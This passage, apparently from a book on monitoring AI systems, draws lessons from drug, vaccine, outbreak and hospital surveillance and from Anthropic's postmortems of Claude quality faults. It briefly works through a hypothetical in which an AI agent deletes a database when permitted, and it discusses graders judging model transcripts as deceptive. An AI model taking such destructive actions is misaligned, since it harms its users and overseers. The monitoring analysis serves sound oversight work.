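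Suppose a service has a million conversations and 200 complaints in an ordinary week. It then gives a new model to a random 10 percent of users and a new system prompt to everyone. The same week, a newspaper explains how to complain. Complaints rise 38 percent, to 276. They could be split in different ways between users who got the new model and those who didn't.

| | Conversations | Complaints if the new model is worse | Complaints if it isn't |
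|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 100,000 | 60 | 28 |
| Old model | 900,000 | 216 | 248 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 276 | 276 |

A before-and-after comparison shows a 38 percent rise in both cases, so it can't identify the cause, but comparing the old and new models during the rollout can. In the first case, the new model gets 60 complaints per 100,000 conversations and the old one gets 24, a ratio of 2.5 (95 percent interval about 1.9 to 3.3). In the second case, the rates are practically equal, so the cause must be something that affected everyone.

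The rollout also shows how much of the rise the new model caused. In the first case, the model accounts for 36 of the 76 extra complaints, since 24 would have been expected in its group anyway. The other 40 came from the new prompt, the newspaper or both. If the company gave this model to everyone, it could expect about 600 complaints a week, three times the original number.

This works only if the groups are alike. Volunteers for a new model are probably heavier users who notice more faults, and people who know they have the new model may look for problems. The company should also assign whole accounts rather than single conversations, so that nobody switches between models. To learn whether the prompt is harmful only with the new model, it would have to randomize the prompt too, which makes four groups.

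### Three faults in Claude in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse, while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models.

| Began | Fault | Known extent | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first; 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | From September 4 |
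| August 25 | Misconfigured servers sometimes produced very improbable tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28; Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
| August 25–26 | A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4 to 12 |

The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code. On August 29, a routine change was made to how requests were shared among servers, and the first fault became much more common afterward. Complaints jumped that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change.

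The share of people affected was larger than the share of requests. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others got none.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The tests were also noisy, and the company didn't run them continuously on the live service. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic already released changes to small groups first, but that can't reveal a fault its measurements don't detect.

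The first fault was so hard to see partly because it affected few requests. Suppose 5 percent of answers are normally bad, and 20 percent are bad on the wrong servers. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises only from 5 to 5.12 percent. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 520,000 graded answers from before the fault began and as many from after. Comparing the two kinds of server would take only about 75 answers from each, so recording which server handled each request can help more than collecting a huge sample.

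Engineers told the faults apart by their symptoms, the models and platforms affected, and what happened when they undid changes. Cloud services run by other companies were a useful comparison because the second and third faults didn't affect them, and the first affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

The compiler bug was the hardest to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until the August change removed it. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports consistent with the bug. It couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. On the drug-safety scale, the evidence is roughly "certain" for Haiku 3.5 and "possible" for the other two.

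### Three more changes in 2026

A similar problem affected Claude Code the following spring. Some customers canceled their subscriptions, and an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It reversed this on April 7.
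- On March 26, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. The API wasn't affected, which suggested that the cause was in the products built around the models.

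Other experiments made the March 26 bug harder to find. One changed how Claude's reasoning was displayed and happened to suppress the bug in most of the sessions staff used for testing. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

The April 16 system prompt change came out on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a before-and-after comparison could easily have led engineers to blame the model. Instead, they removed lines from the prompt and repeated their tests, a method called **ablation**. One test showed that the prompt lowered scores by 3 percent for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the new model couldn't be the whole explanation.

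Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders can't check the figures. But they contain unflattering admissions, and in both cases users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic has since promised broader tests of prompt changes and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable.

### Who is responsible

Changing one component at a time can also help show how much each one contributed. In the database case, an investigator might run the task 100 times in each of four setups, with these invented results.

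| Model | System prompt | Allowed to delete? | Runs with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Deployer's | Yes | 12 |
| Another developer's | Deployer's | Yes | 11 |
| Original | Standard | Yes | 1 |
| Original | Deployer's | No | 0 |

Changing the model makes almost no difference, while changing the prompt prevents most deletions, which suggests the deployer was responsible. But removing the permission prevents all of them, so whoever granted it also contributed.

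Responsibility depends on more than these results. The user may have granted the permission despite a clear warning, or the developer may have known that such prompts were dangerous and told nobody. Investigators need contracts, warnings and internal messages to determine who was responsible. In the 2026 Claude Code case, Anthropic was both developer and deployer, and the faults came from its choices as deployer.

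### The case of Lucia de Berk

In 2003, a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murdering patients, and the next year an appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven. A court acquitted her at a retrial in 2010. Her case shows how a cluster can seem to prove guilt when investigators choose a suspect before counting incidents.

At the original trial of Lucia de Berk, the court heard that an innocent nurse had a 1 in 342 million chance of being present at so many incidents. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) examined this calculation in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*. De Berk had worked 201 of 1,734 shifts on three wards, and 14 of the 27 incidents happened during her shifts, compared with about three expected.

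The court's expert had calculated a p-value for each ward and multiplied them. That is a mistake, because a nurse with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 on each of three wards would get a product of 0.125. Combining the wards' data instead gives a p-value of 1 in 3.8 million.

Even that figure assumes that every nurse has the same underlying rate of incidents. Some nurses work with sicker patients or call a doctor sooner. Gill and colleagues let the rate vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution, which gives the chance of k or more incidents as

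(m / (1 + m))^k

where m is the expected number. With m = 3.13 and k = 14, the chance is 1 in 49. The exponential distribution is an assumption, and it implies large differences, since in two-thirds of pairs one nurse would have at least twice the other's rate. The true probability is therefore uncertain, but the example shows how much the original figure depended on treating nurses as identical.

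No formula could correct the flaws in the data. Investigators discarded incidents that happened outside de Berk's shifts and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew she was the suspect. They also thought the number of incidents at one hospital was unusually high. The hospital's director hadn't told them that the ward had even more incidents two years earlier, when it had a different name.

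*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), written as guidance for the Royal Statistical Society, includes an example in which a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year and deaths rise from 100 to 200 after it hires an innocent nurse. If experts call 10 percent of deaths suspicious in both years, the number of suspicious deaths doubles from 10 to 20. But if knowing about the nurse makes them call 5 percent suspicious before her arrival and 15 percent after, the number rises sixfold, from 5 to 30.

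A bad reputation can make an AI model look worse than another that fails equally often. Suppose graders can see the models' names and call 15 percent of the notorious model's doubtful transcripts deceptive, but 5 percent of the other's. The notorious model will look three times as deceptive on those transcripts. Editors can make this worse by searching for reports about it but not about its competitors.

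Green and colleagues recommend that experts judge each death without knowing whether the suspect was present. For AI, graders should judge transcripts with the model's name removed, and investigators should fix their definition of an incident and search for incidents in the same way for every model. They should also test a suspicion about a model on incidents that happen after it arises, because the cluster that raised the suspicion can't independently test it.

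It is easier to blame a model than a nurse on the same statistical evidence, because software faults are far more common than murderous nurses. In an example from *Statistical Analyses in the case of an Italian nurse* (2022), strong evidence raises the probability of guilt from one in a million to only one in a thousand. If one update in 20 causes a serious fault, evidence of the same strength would raise the probability that an update is at fault from 5 to 98 percent. But that calculation depends on an accurate count, and it doesn't rule out another change made at the same time.

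Investigators need a dated list of everything that changed, including changes that seem irrelevant. Green and colleagues describe an English neonatal ward where a rise in deaths had led to suspicions of misconduct. A statistician worked out the date the death rate rose, and a neonatologist recognized it as the date the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula.

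## How alarms have performed for drugs, vaccines and outbreaks

AI monitoring is too new to have a long record of alarms that later proved right or wrong, but medicine has one. Researchers can take a drug database as it stood years ago, run a detection rule on it, and check the alarms against harms that regulators have since recognized.

### Who screens the drug reports

The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) collects reports of suspected drug reactions from manufacturers, health professionals and consumers. Its entries use standard terms from the MedDRA medical dictionary, and the FDA publishes a new batch every quarter, according to *Assessment of the Potential Adverse Events Related to Ribavirin-Interferon Combination*. FDA staff screen the reports with disproportionality statistics, and experts review the drug-reaction pairs with the strongest statistical associations. A review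 can lead to a new label warning or the drug's withdrawal.

The European equivalent is EudraVigilance. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that the European Medicines Agency and national authorities regularly search it for **signals**, possible links between a drug and a harm that deserve investigation. An expert committee then evaluates the signals and can recommend regulatory action. *Signal management and risk minimization strategy* describes how, in Italy, regional centers and the national agency first read the relevant reports one by one and search the medical literature. A signal goes forward only if this evidence justifies further analysis.

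Reports are an important source of warnings, but not the only one. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites a count of 228 FDA safety communications. FAERS, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, was the initial source for 87 of them (38 percent). That figure doesn't separate statistical alarms from reports that a reviewer noticed.

### How often the statistics came first

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) measured how much earlier statistical methods could have detected harms that regulators eventually found. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 405 important reactions to the official descriptions of 191 products. Yolanda Alvarez and her colleagues used EudraVigilance data to check whether the common rule for the proportional reporting ratio (at least three reports and a confidence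 interval entirely above 1) would have flagged each reaction sooner.

The rule flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54 percent) before regulators raised them, on average 2.45 years earlier. It flagged 79 after regulators raised them and never flagged the other 109. The researchers found a clear explanation for 111 of these 188 late or missed flags. They concluded that statistics should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

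Getting the early warnings would have meant evaluating the 1,561 pairs the rule flagged, about 36 a month. That is 7.2 evaluations for each reaction caught early, so only about 14 percent would have led to an earlier discovery. The rule's actual positive predictive value may be higher than 14 percent, because some of the other pairs could have been real harms that regulators hadn't yet recognized by 2007.

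The average lead of 2.45 years probably overstates the benefit, because it covers only the 217 successes and an assessor who saw three or four early reports might have waited for more. The study also can't count harms that both the statistics and the regulators missed.

### Tests with known answers

Another kind of test uses a reference set, a list of drug-harm pairs that experts have already classified as true or false. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) compiled 165 true pairs and 234 false ones, covering 181 drugs and four serious events: heart attack, kidney failure, liver injury, and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The EU-ADR project also built a set of well-known harms.

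*Performance of Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection Algorithms* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2013) used OMOP's set to test the algorithms that analysts routinely apply to the FDA's reports. The algorithms were reasonably accurate, and those that dealt with confounding and masking did better. Some harms were easier to detect than others, so the best data source may depend on the harm.

The usual measure in such tests is the **area under the curve** (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In *A Method to Combine Signals from Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2015), drug reports alone had an AUC of 0.76, and combining them with either health records or insurance claims raised it to 0.82.

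A method with an AUC of 0.76 could still raise mostly false alarms in a database where true pairs are rare. Suppose the scores of true and false pairs follow normal curves with the same spread. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of false pairs would then catch only 26 percent of true ones. In OMOP's set, where 41 percent of the pairs are true, 79 percent of the alarms would be right. In a working database where only 1 percent of pairs are true, 5 percent would be right. An AUC of 0.82 would raise that figure to 7 percent.

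### Why well-known harms can flatter an algorithm

Regulators want to find harms that nobody knows about yet, but OMOP's true pairs were already well known. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, warn that public knowledge of a harm can change how often people report it. An algorithm may then "detect" a harm partly because the harm's discovery prompted people to report it.

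The reference set can also make the test circular. Many of OMOP's pairs came from the medical literature, so an algorithm that searches the literature for harms would be searching the source of the answers it is tested against. Harpaz and colleagues therefore left the literature out when they used OMOP's set in a later study.

Some biases make the algorithm look worse than it is. After a warning, doctors may stop giving the drug to vulnerable patients, which would reduce the number of cases. Some of the "false" pairs may also be true, and an algorithm that flagged those would be wrongly penalized. The later study dropped 40 of OMOP's 234 "false" pairs for that reason.

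A fairer test gives the algorithm only data from before a harm was added to the drug's label. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues started with 975 changes to drug labels that the FDA had announced in 2013. They removed harms that weren't really new or were unsuitable for testing, and merged different names for the same condition. This left 62 true pairs of drug and harm, each with the date of its label change, and they added 75 false pairs. An analyst can then run an algorithm on data from, say, three years before each label change.

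In *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues used both kinds of test on combinations of drug reports, insurance claims, medical literature and web searches. Combining sources raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.09 on OMOP's set. On the dated set, it added 7 to 22 months of warning before the label change. The FDA may have known about some harms well before it changed the label, so the lead over the FDA's own knowledge was probably shorter.

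### What recent reviews say

*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes a comparison across several databases in which no algorithm was consistently best. Gains in sensitivity often reduced the share of alarms that were true. That share also fell as a drug got older, because more kinds of patients took it and background reports accumulated.

The threshold seems to matter more than the disproportionality measure it is applied to. PROTECT, a European research project, concluded that analysts could choose the measure largely for convenience, according to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*. The threshold should depend on how early analysts want the alarm and how many signals they have the staff to assess. PROTECT also found that analyzing reports separately by age group and country worked better than adjusting a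 single overall figure for those differences.

Health records can show how many people took a drug, which voluntary reports cannot, but so far they have rarely produced the first warning. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) cites a review of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9 percent were based on epidemiological data, and in most of those cases the data were used to check a signal that had come from elsewhere.

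In a pilot study of a British database of family doctors' records, reviewers examined around 500 statistical signals and closed more than 400 at the first stage. The FDA ran three pilot studies in Sentinel, its network of health data. The alarms matched the drugs' known safety profiles, and staff classified none as a new signal. The matches are some evidence that the method works, but they don't establish that it can find unsuspected harms.

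### Vaccines with and without a denominator

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects voluntary reports about vaccines in the US. Its best-known success came in 1999, when it received reports of intussusception in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine, and its manufacturer withdrew it later that year. The condition is rare and distinctive, so even a small number of reports stood out.

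The number of reports alone can't give the risk. Suppose a condition affects 52 infants in 100,000 each year, or about one in 100,000 each week. If 200,000 infants get a harmless vaccine, about two will develop the condition in the following week anyway, so ten reports would be five times the expected number. If a million infants get the vaccine, about ten cases would be expected by chance.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink avoids this problem by using health plan records, which list each plan's members and the vaccines they received. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* describes how the Datalink began with children under six in four plans. Researchers put every plan's records into the same format, defined 34 outcomes by diagnostic code, and sent the results of routine quality checks back to the plans.

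A denominator doesn't prevent false alarms if the baseline is wrong. The Datalink's developers first tried sequential tests on two vaccines with known risks, the early rotavirus vaccine and the older whooping cough vaccine. The tests on the whooping cough vaccine produced the misleading seizure result, probably because data collection had improved. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the team found the problem by examining the raw data from each site.

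Comparing vaccinated people with others over the same period reduces the risk of such errors. In a 2023 study, Nelson and colleagues followed their sequential tests with a comparison against people who had attended routine checkups, and adjusted for further differences between the groups. Few studies go this far. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) reviewed 18 studies that used rapid vaccine monitoring. Twelve aimed only to detect signals and reported no rigorous follow-up, so their alarms provide little evidence of how often such systems are right.

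Voluntary reports can still give useful early warning when a problem is large. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* applied the proportional reporting ratio to past reports from Victoria, Australia. The ratio would have flagged two known problems with flu vaccines early, fever 15 days before the actual alert and allergic reactions 11 days before. Otherwise, it crossed the threshold only in the first two weeks of the 2011 season. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which problems they were looking for.

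### Outbreak algorithms on simulated data

In *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, Bédubourg and Le Strat ran 21 methods on 231,000 simulated series with different trends, seasonal patterns and levels of overdispersion. Here are five of the methods.

| Method | False alarms, share of weeks with no outbreak | Outbreaks detected | Weekly alarms that were true |
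|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal regression, negative binomial | 0.7% | 45% | 68% |
| Farrington, revised | 1.0% | 43% | 58% |
| Farrington, original | 2.3% | 57% | 45% |
| Bayesian method ("Bayes 3") | 11.1% | 83% | 24% |
| CUSUM with a regression baseline | 44.2% | 84% | 10% |

Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that no method could reliably monitor a large system. The methods with few false alarms missed most outbreaks, and those that caught most outbreaks would have overwhelmed staff with false alarms. The CUSUM's result is partly due to its threshold, which the study left at the software's default instead of choosing one that would keep false alarms to a tolerable number.

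Outbreaks occurred in 6.2 percent of the simulated weeks, and 58 percent of the revised Farrington method's alarms were true. If outbreaks had occurred in 1 percent of the weeks, about 17 percent of its alarms would have been true.

The revision's developers, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, reported in *An improved algorithm for outbreak detection in multiple surveillance systems* that it raised far fewer alarms with good overall performance, and was even more sensitive in some cases. In the French simulation, it cut false alarms by more than half, but the share of outbreaks detected also fell, from 57 to 43 percent. Enki and colleagues found a much smaller drop in detection on their series built from real English data.

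Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the workload. At the rates Enki and colleagues measured, weekly checks on their 959 diseases would produce roughly 810 false alarms a year (about 16 a week) with the original method and between 380 and 430 (about eight a week) with the revision. Diseases with typical counts of one to four a week had the lowest false alarm rate but produced the most false alarms, because there were so many such diseases. A company that monitors hundreds of small complaint series should expect the same pattern.

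### Outbreak algorithms on real data

Real outbreaks make a more convincing test, but few have well-documented dates. *Lean back and wait for the alarm* tested six algorithms on hospital infections, including seven sporadic outbreaks of drug-resistant bacteria and other infections. Five detected all seven outbreaks, and the sixth, a negative binomial CUSUM, missed two. With so few outbreaks, an algorithm that detected all of them could still have a true detection rate of only about 65 percent.

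The algorithms had more trouble with infections that were always present at some level. They raised too many false alarms in nine of 42 tests on such data, and six of those nine used Farrington's method. A method that works well on national disease counts may therefore need different settings for a single hospital.

Another solution is to model many sites together. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* simulated sick leave at 50 companies and compared a shared model with the revised Farrington method, which treats each company separately. The shared model's false alarm rate was much closer to the intended 2.5 percent. This approach would suit AI deployers that each have few incidents, provided they count incidents the same way.

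### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends tried to use Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published that figure.

Google Flu Trends' designers had to choose from a huge number of search terms with only a small amount of flu data to fit them to. Some terms, including searches about high school basketball, matched flu only because both peaked in winter. The designers removed the odd ones by hand, but the model still partly tracked winter rather than flu. It completely missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

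Google updated the model in 2009, but the errors continued. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the service was predicting more than double the CDC's figure, as *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Healthy people probably search for flu when it's in the news, so a rise in searches can reflect news coverage as well as illness.

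An error that lasts for 100 weeks is easy to detect and to correct in part. Lazer and Kennedy (2014) point out that even three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu levels better than Google's model. Combining the two and regularly recalibrating the model worked best. For example, suppose the model estimated 9 percent three weeks ago and the CDC later reported 5 percent for that week. The model's estimate was 1.8 times the CDC's figure, so dividing its current estimate of 10 percent by 1.8 gives a corrected estimate of 5.6 percent.

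Counts of social media posts about AI misbehavior have the same weakness, and the same remedy could work. An analyst would need a slower but more reliable count of the same behavior, such as a company's audited sample of agent sessions. Without one, the analyst can't tell when the number of posts has begun to diverge from the number of incidents.

### Which of these conditions AI data meet

Alarms in medicine have been most useful where products and harms had standard codes, someone knew how many people were exposed, staff could investigate, and an authority could act on what they found. These conditions hold unevenly for AI data.

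| Condition | Drugs, vaccines and outbreaks | Public AI incident data | AI companies' own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded products and harms | Largely met | Weak: no standard classification, and often no model version | Met for products; each company defines its own harms |
| Known denominator | Met in health-plan records, not in voluntary reports | Rarely met outside driverless cars | Mostly met |
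| Staff to investigate | Met, but limited | Mostly absent: editors record allegations | Available, but outsiders can't check their work |
| Power to act | Met | Absent from the databases themselves | Met, though acting may cost the company money |

Product codes are useful partly because one ingredient can appear in several products. In July 2013, the FDA announced label changes about an intestinal disease for two blood-pressure drugs, Benicar and Tribenzor. Olmesartan is Benicar's active ingredient and one of three in Tribenzor, so Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues could identify it as the likely cause. Two AI apps can share a model in the same way, but an incident report that names only the apps would not show the connection. Investigators would need a register of which model version each app used and when.

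Staffing may be the hardest condition to meet outside the companies. At the European study's rate of 7.2 evaluations per early discovery, a public body that wanted to catch 20 AI harms early each year would have to investigate about 144 alarms. The number could be much higher, because AI reports are coded less well than drug reports and investigators would often need logs that only the company holds.

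AI companies have better data and can change or withdraw a model within hours. But OpenAI's response to the alerts before the Hugging Face attack shows that good data and the power to act aren't enough if staff misjudge an alarm. A drug company doesn't have the final say on whether a signal about its product is real, because regulators can examine the evidence themselves. No outside body has comparable access to most AI systems' data.

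## How alarms have performed in hospitals, on roads and in aircraft

Outsiders do have that kind of access to English hospitals. Public hospitals send details of every admission to a national database, which researchers and the regulator search for unusual death rates. To judge which rates are unusual, they have to adjust for how sick each hospital's patients are.

### Expected deaths and funnel plots

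**Risk adjustment** gives each hospital an expected number of deaths based on its patients. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at Imperial College London that uses details such as age, diagnosis, other illnesses, neighborhood deprivation and whether the admission was an emergency to estimate each patient's chance of dying. The sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths. Three patients with risks of 2, 10 and 40 percent add 0.52 expected deaths. A hospital with 60 deaths and 50 expected has a relative risk of 60/50, or 1.2.

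Small hospitals tend to have the most extreme relative risks by chance alone, so a league table would put many of them at the top or the bottom. A **funnel plot** deals with this by plotting each hospital's relative risk against its expected deaths, E, with limits that narrow as E grows. Under the Poisson model, limits at three standard deviations are

1 ± 3/√E

| Expected deaths | Limits | A relative risk of 1.4 is |
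|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 to 1.75 | inside |
| 100 | 0.70 to 1.30 | outside |
| 900 | 0.90 to 1.10 | far outside |

A funnel plot compares hospitals over one period. To watch a hospital over time, the Imperial system uses a CUSUM, which it updates after every patient. On a chart designed to detect doubled odds of death, a death raises the sum by 0.67 if the patient's risk was 2 percent and by 0.36 if it was 40 percent. Survival lowers the sum by 0.02 for a patient with a 2 percent risk and by 0.34 for one with a 40 percent risk.

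Risk adjustment can only use what hospitals record. The Imperial model has no direct measure of how severe a patient's disease is. A hospital that records its patients' other illnesses more thoroughly gets a higher expected number of deaths. If a hospital had 60 deaths and better records raised the expected number from 50 to 60, its relative risk would fall from 1.2 to 1 without any change in care.

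### Bristol and Shipman

At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an abnormally high death rate among children who had heart surgery went undetected for years. *Accounting for failure*, a study of English healthcare regulation, reports that the public inquiry partly blamed the hospital's "club culture". In 1999, the inquiry commissioned the Imperial group to analyze the surgical results, and routine hospital records confirmed the serious concerns people already had. Those records went back to 1984, so poor data alone doesn't explain the delay.

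The case of the family doctor Harold Shipman is a harder test, because no figures on individual doctors' death rates were available. He murdered at least 215 patients, and probably 45 more, before his arrest in 1998. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a risk-adjusted CUSUM could in theory have detected him at the end of 1985, before nearly 200 of these 260 confirmed and probable victims died.

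Any such alarm would also have flagged innocent doctors. Imperial researchers ran CUSUMs on 1,009 family doctors, including Shipman, for 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the researchers widened the limits to allow for this variation. Charts designed to detect an increase of four standard deviations raised alarms for 12 doctors, including Shipman. An investigation of the other 11 found that many of their patients had died in care homes, which probably explained their high rates.

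In *Following Shipman* (2003), more sensitive charts, designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations, flagged 33 doctors. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If the rest were like this sample, the stricter charts would flag about 300 innocent doctors over seven years and the more sensitive ones about 860. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend treating an alarm as a first screen, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

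They also describe a plan to register patients with a practice instead of an individual doctor as a practical obstacle. If one doctor in a practice of five has twice the expected deaths and the others have the expected number, the practice's total is only 20 percent too high. A company that records complaints by product will have the same difficulty if one of five models behind a product is faulty.

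*Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* uses Bristol and Shipman to illustrate the distinction between common-cause and special-cause variation, which control charts are based on. Common-cause variation comes from the whole process, so reducing it means changing the process. Special-cause variation has a specific source that someone can look for. A chart can suggest that a doctor's results have a special cause, but it can't show whether the cause is murder or a contract with a nursing home.

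### What England's mortality alerts uncovered

The Imperial system has sent monthly alerts to English hospital trusts since 2007. It covers 122 diagnoses and procedures, and each series has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per year. Staff withhold an alert if the expected number of deaths is below five or if the trust has had the same alert in the past nine months. An early alert was critical in triggering the first investigation of Mid Staffordshire.

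*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined what happened to 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), asked hospitals to investigate 154 of them. The hospitals' findings are below, and the first three can overlap.

| Finding | Share of the 154 alerts |
|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 69% |
| Problems with how staff coded records | 50% |
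| Failings in care that may have affected patients' outcomes | 25% |
| No need for improvement, or only an unusual mix of patients | 13% |

The system's positive predictive value could therefore be 69 percent or 25 percent, depending on what counts as a true alarm. The higher figure is probably too generous. Reviewers typically read the notes of 24 patients per alert, and reading that many might reveal something to improve at almost any hospital. Without similar reviews at hospitals that had no alert, we can't tell how much the alerts helped. The lower figure depends on hospitals admitting that their own failings may have harmed patients, so it may be too low.

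Following up the alerts was slow and laborious. Letters reached hospitals 13 to 22 weeks after the death rate crossed the threshold, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of a year. Hospitals reviewed 3,856 sets of notes in all, or about 100 for every alert in which failings may have affected outcomes.

Hospitals found deficiencies in care less often after a second alert for the same condition within a year (52 percent of cases) than after a single alert (75 percent). One possible reason is that a lasting difference in patients or coding keeps setting off the same alarm. The CQC was also less likely to pursue an alert if the hospital had already had one for that condition in the past year. For 62 percent of all 204 cases, its files contained no reason for the decision to pursue or close them.

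### Did the alerts save lives?

The Imperial group also studied deaths before and after 172 alerts. It reported that the risk of death fell by 61 percent in the nine months after an alert, but the average monthly counts behind that figure are less impressive.

| Period | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months of the year before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last three months of that year | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
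| Months 1 to 3 after the alert | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 10 to 12 after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |
| Months 22 and 23 after | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.06 |

The ratio fell from 1.89 to 1.14, a drop of about 40 percent. The 61 percent figure is probably larger because the model compares the later months with a projection in which risk keeps rising by 5 percent a month. Without a nine-month gap, the same model gives a fall of 38 percent. Extending the 5 percent monthly rise for nine more months increases that to about 60 percent.

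A bigger problem for the claim that alerts saved lives is that most of the fall came in the first three months, before the letters arrived. Some hospitals may have noticed the deaths themselves and acted early, and site visits provided some evidence of this. But **regression to the mean** would produce the same pattern. A group chosen because its latest results were extreme will usually have less extreme results next time, even if nobody acts.

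Suppose 1,000 hospital departments each expect six deaths a quarter and all provide the same care. In a given quarter, about 43 of them will have 11 or more deaths by chance, averaging about 12 each. In the next quarter, those 43 will average about six. If they had been sent warning letters in between, their deaths would fall by about half even if the letters had no effect.

Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance could have produced 49 of the 255 alerts in the period, or 19 percent. They say the true share may be higher, because their estimate assumes that every hospital has the same underlying death rate. Chance also inflates the peak in genuine cases, so some of the later improvement in those cases would have happened without the alerts. They conclude that they can't tell from the data whether the alerts caused the fall.

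Delaying a random half of the letters would be a better test, because regression to the mean would affect both halves equally. But the delay would be hard to defend if patients were at risk. An AI company that fixes a minor fault after an alarm could run such a test more easily, through a randomized staged rollout of the fix.

### A risk score that failed to predict inspections

Inspecting every hospital often is expensive, so English regulators used statistics to decide which to inspect first. The CQC's tool, Intelligent Monitoring, combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistleblowers' reports and staff flu vaccination. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. A hospital trust's overall score was its total as a percentage of the worst possible total. With 150 indicators, a trust with two scored as elevated risk and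 eight as risk would get 12 out of 300, or 4 percent.

*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 later inspections. The inspections were a good test because the CQC had committed to inspecting every trust, whatever its score.

| | Inspectors found poor performance | Inspectors found good performance |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1 to 3) | 39 | 11 |
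| Low risk (bands 4 to 6) | 43 | 10 |

Inspectors gave poor ratings to 78 percent of the trusts scored as high-risk and 81 percent of those scored as low-risk, so the score did not help identify poor trusts. The tool was right 47.6 percent of the time, while labeling every trust poor would have been right 80 percent of the time.

It did little better at finding the worst trusts. Only six of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated "Inadequate" were in the highest risk band, which also included 21 trusts with better ratings. Overall accuracy on this task was 72.8 percent, whereas predicting that no trust was inadequate would have been 87 percent accurate.

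Inspectors' ratings aren't a perfect measure of care. Trusts could also have changed between the score and the inspection, although the average gap was only 77 days. The score probably failed partly because adding up 150 indicators hides local problems. A dangerous maternity unit might affect only two or three of them, and the score gave a death rate no more weight than staff vaccinations. Cecil and colleagues argue that alerts for specific conditions should work better. That is plausible, but nobody has tested their alerts against inspections in the same way.

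### The ignition switch that regulators missed

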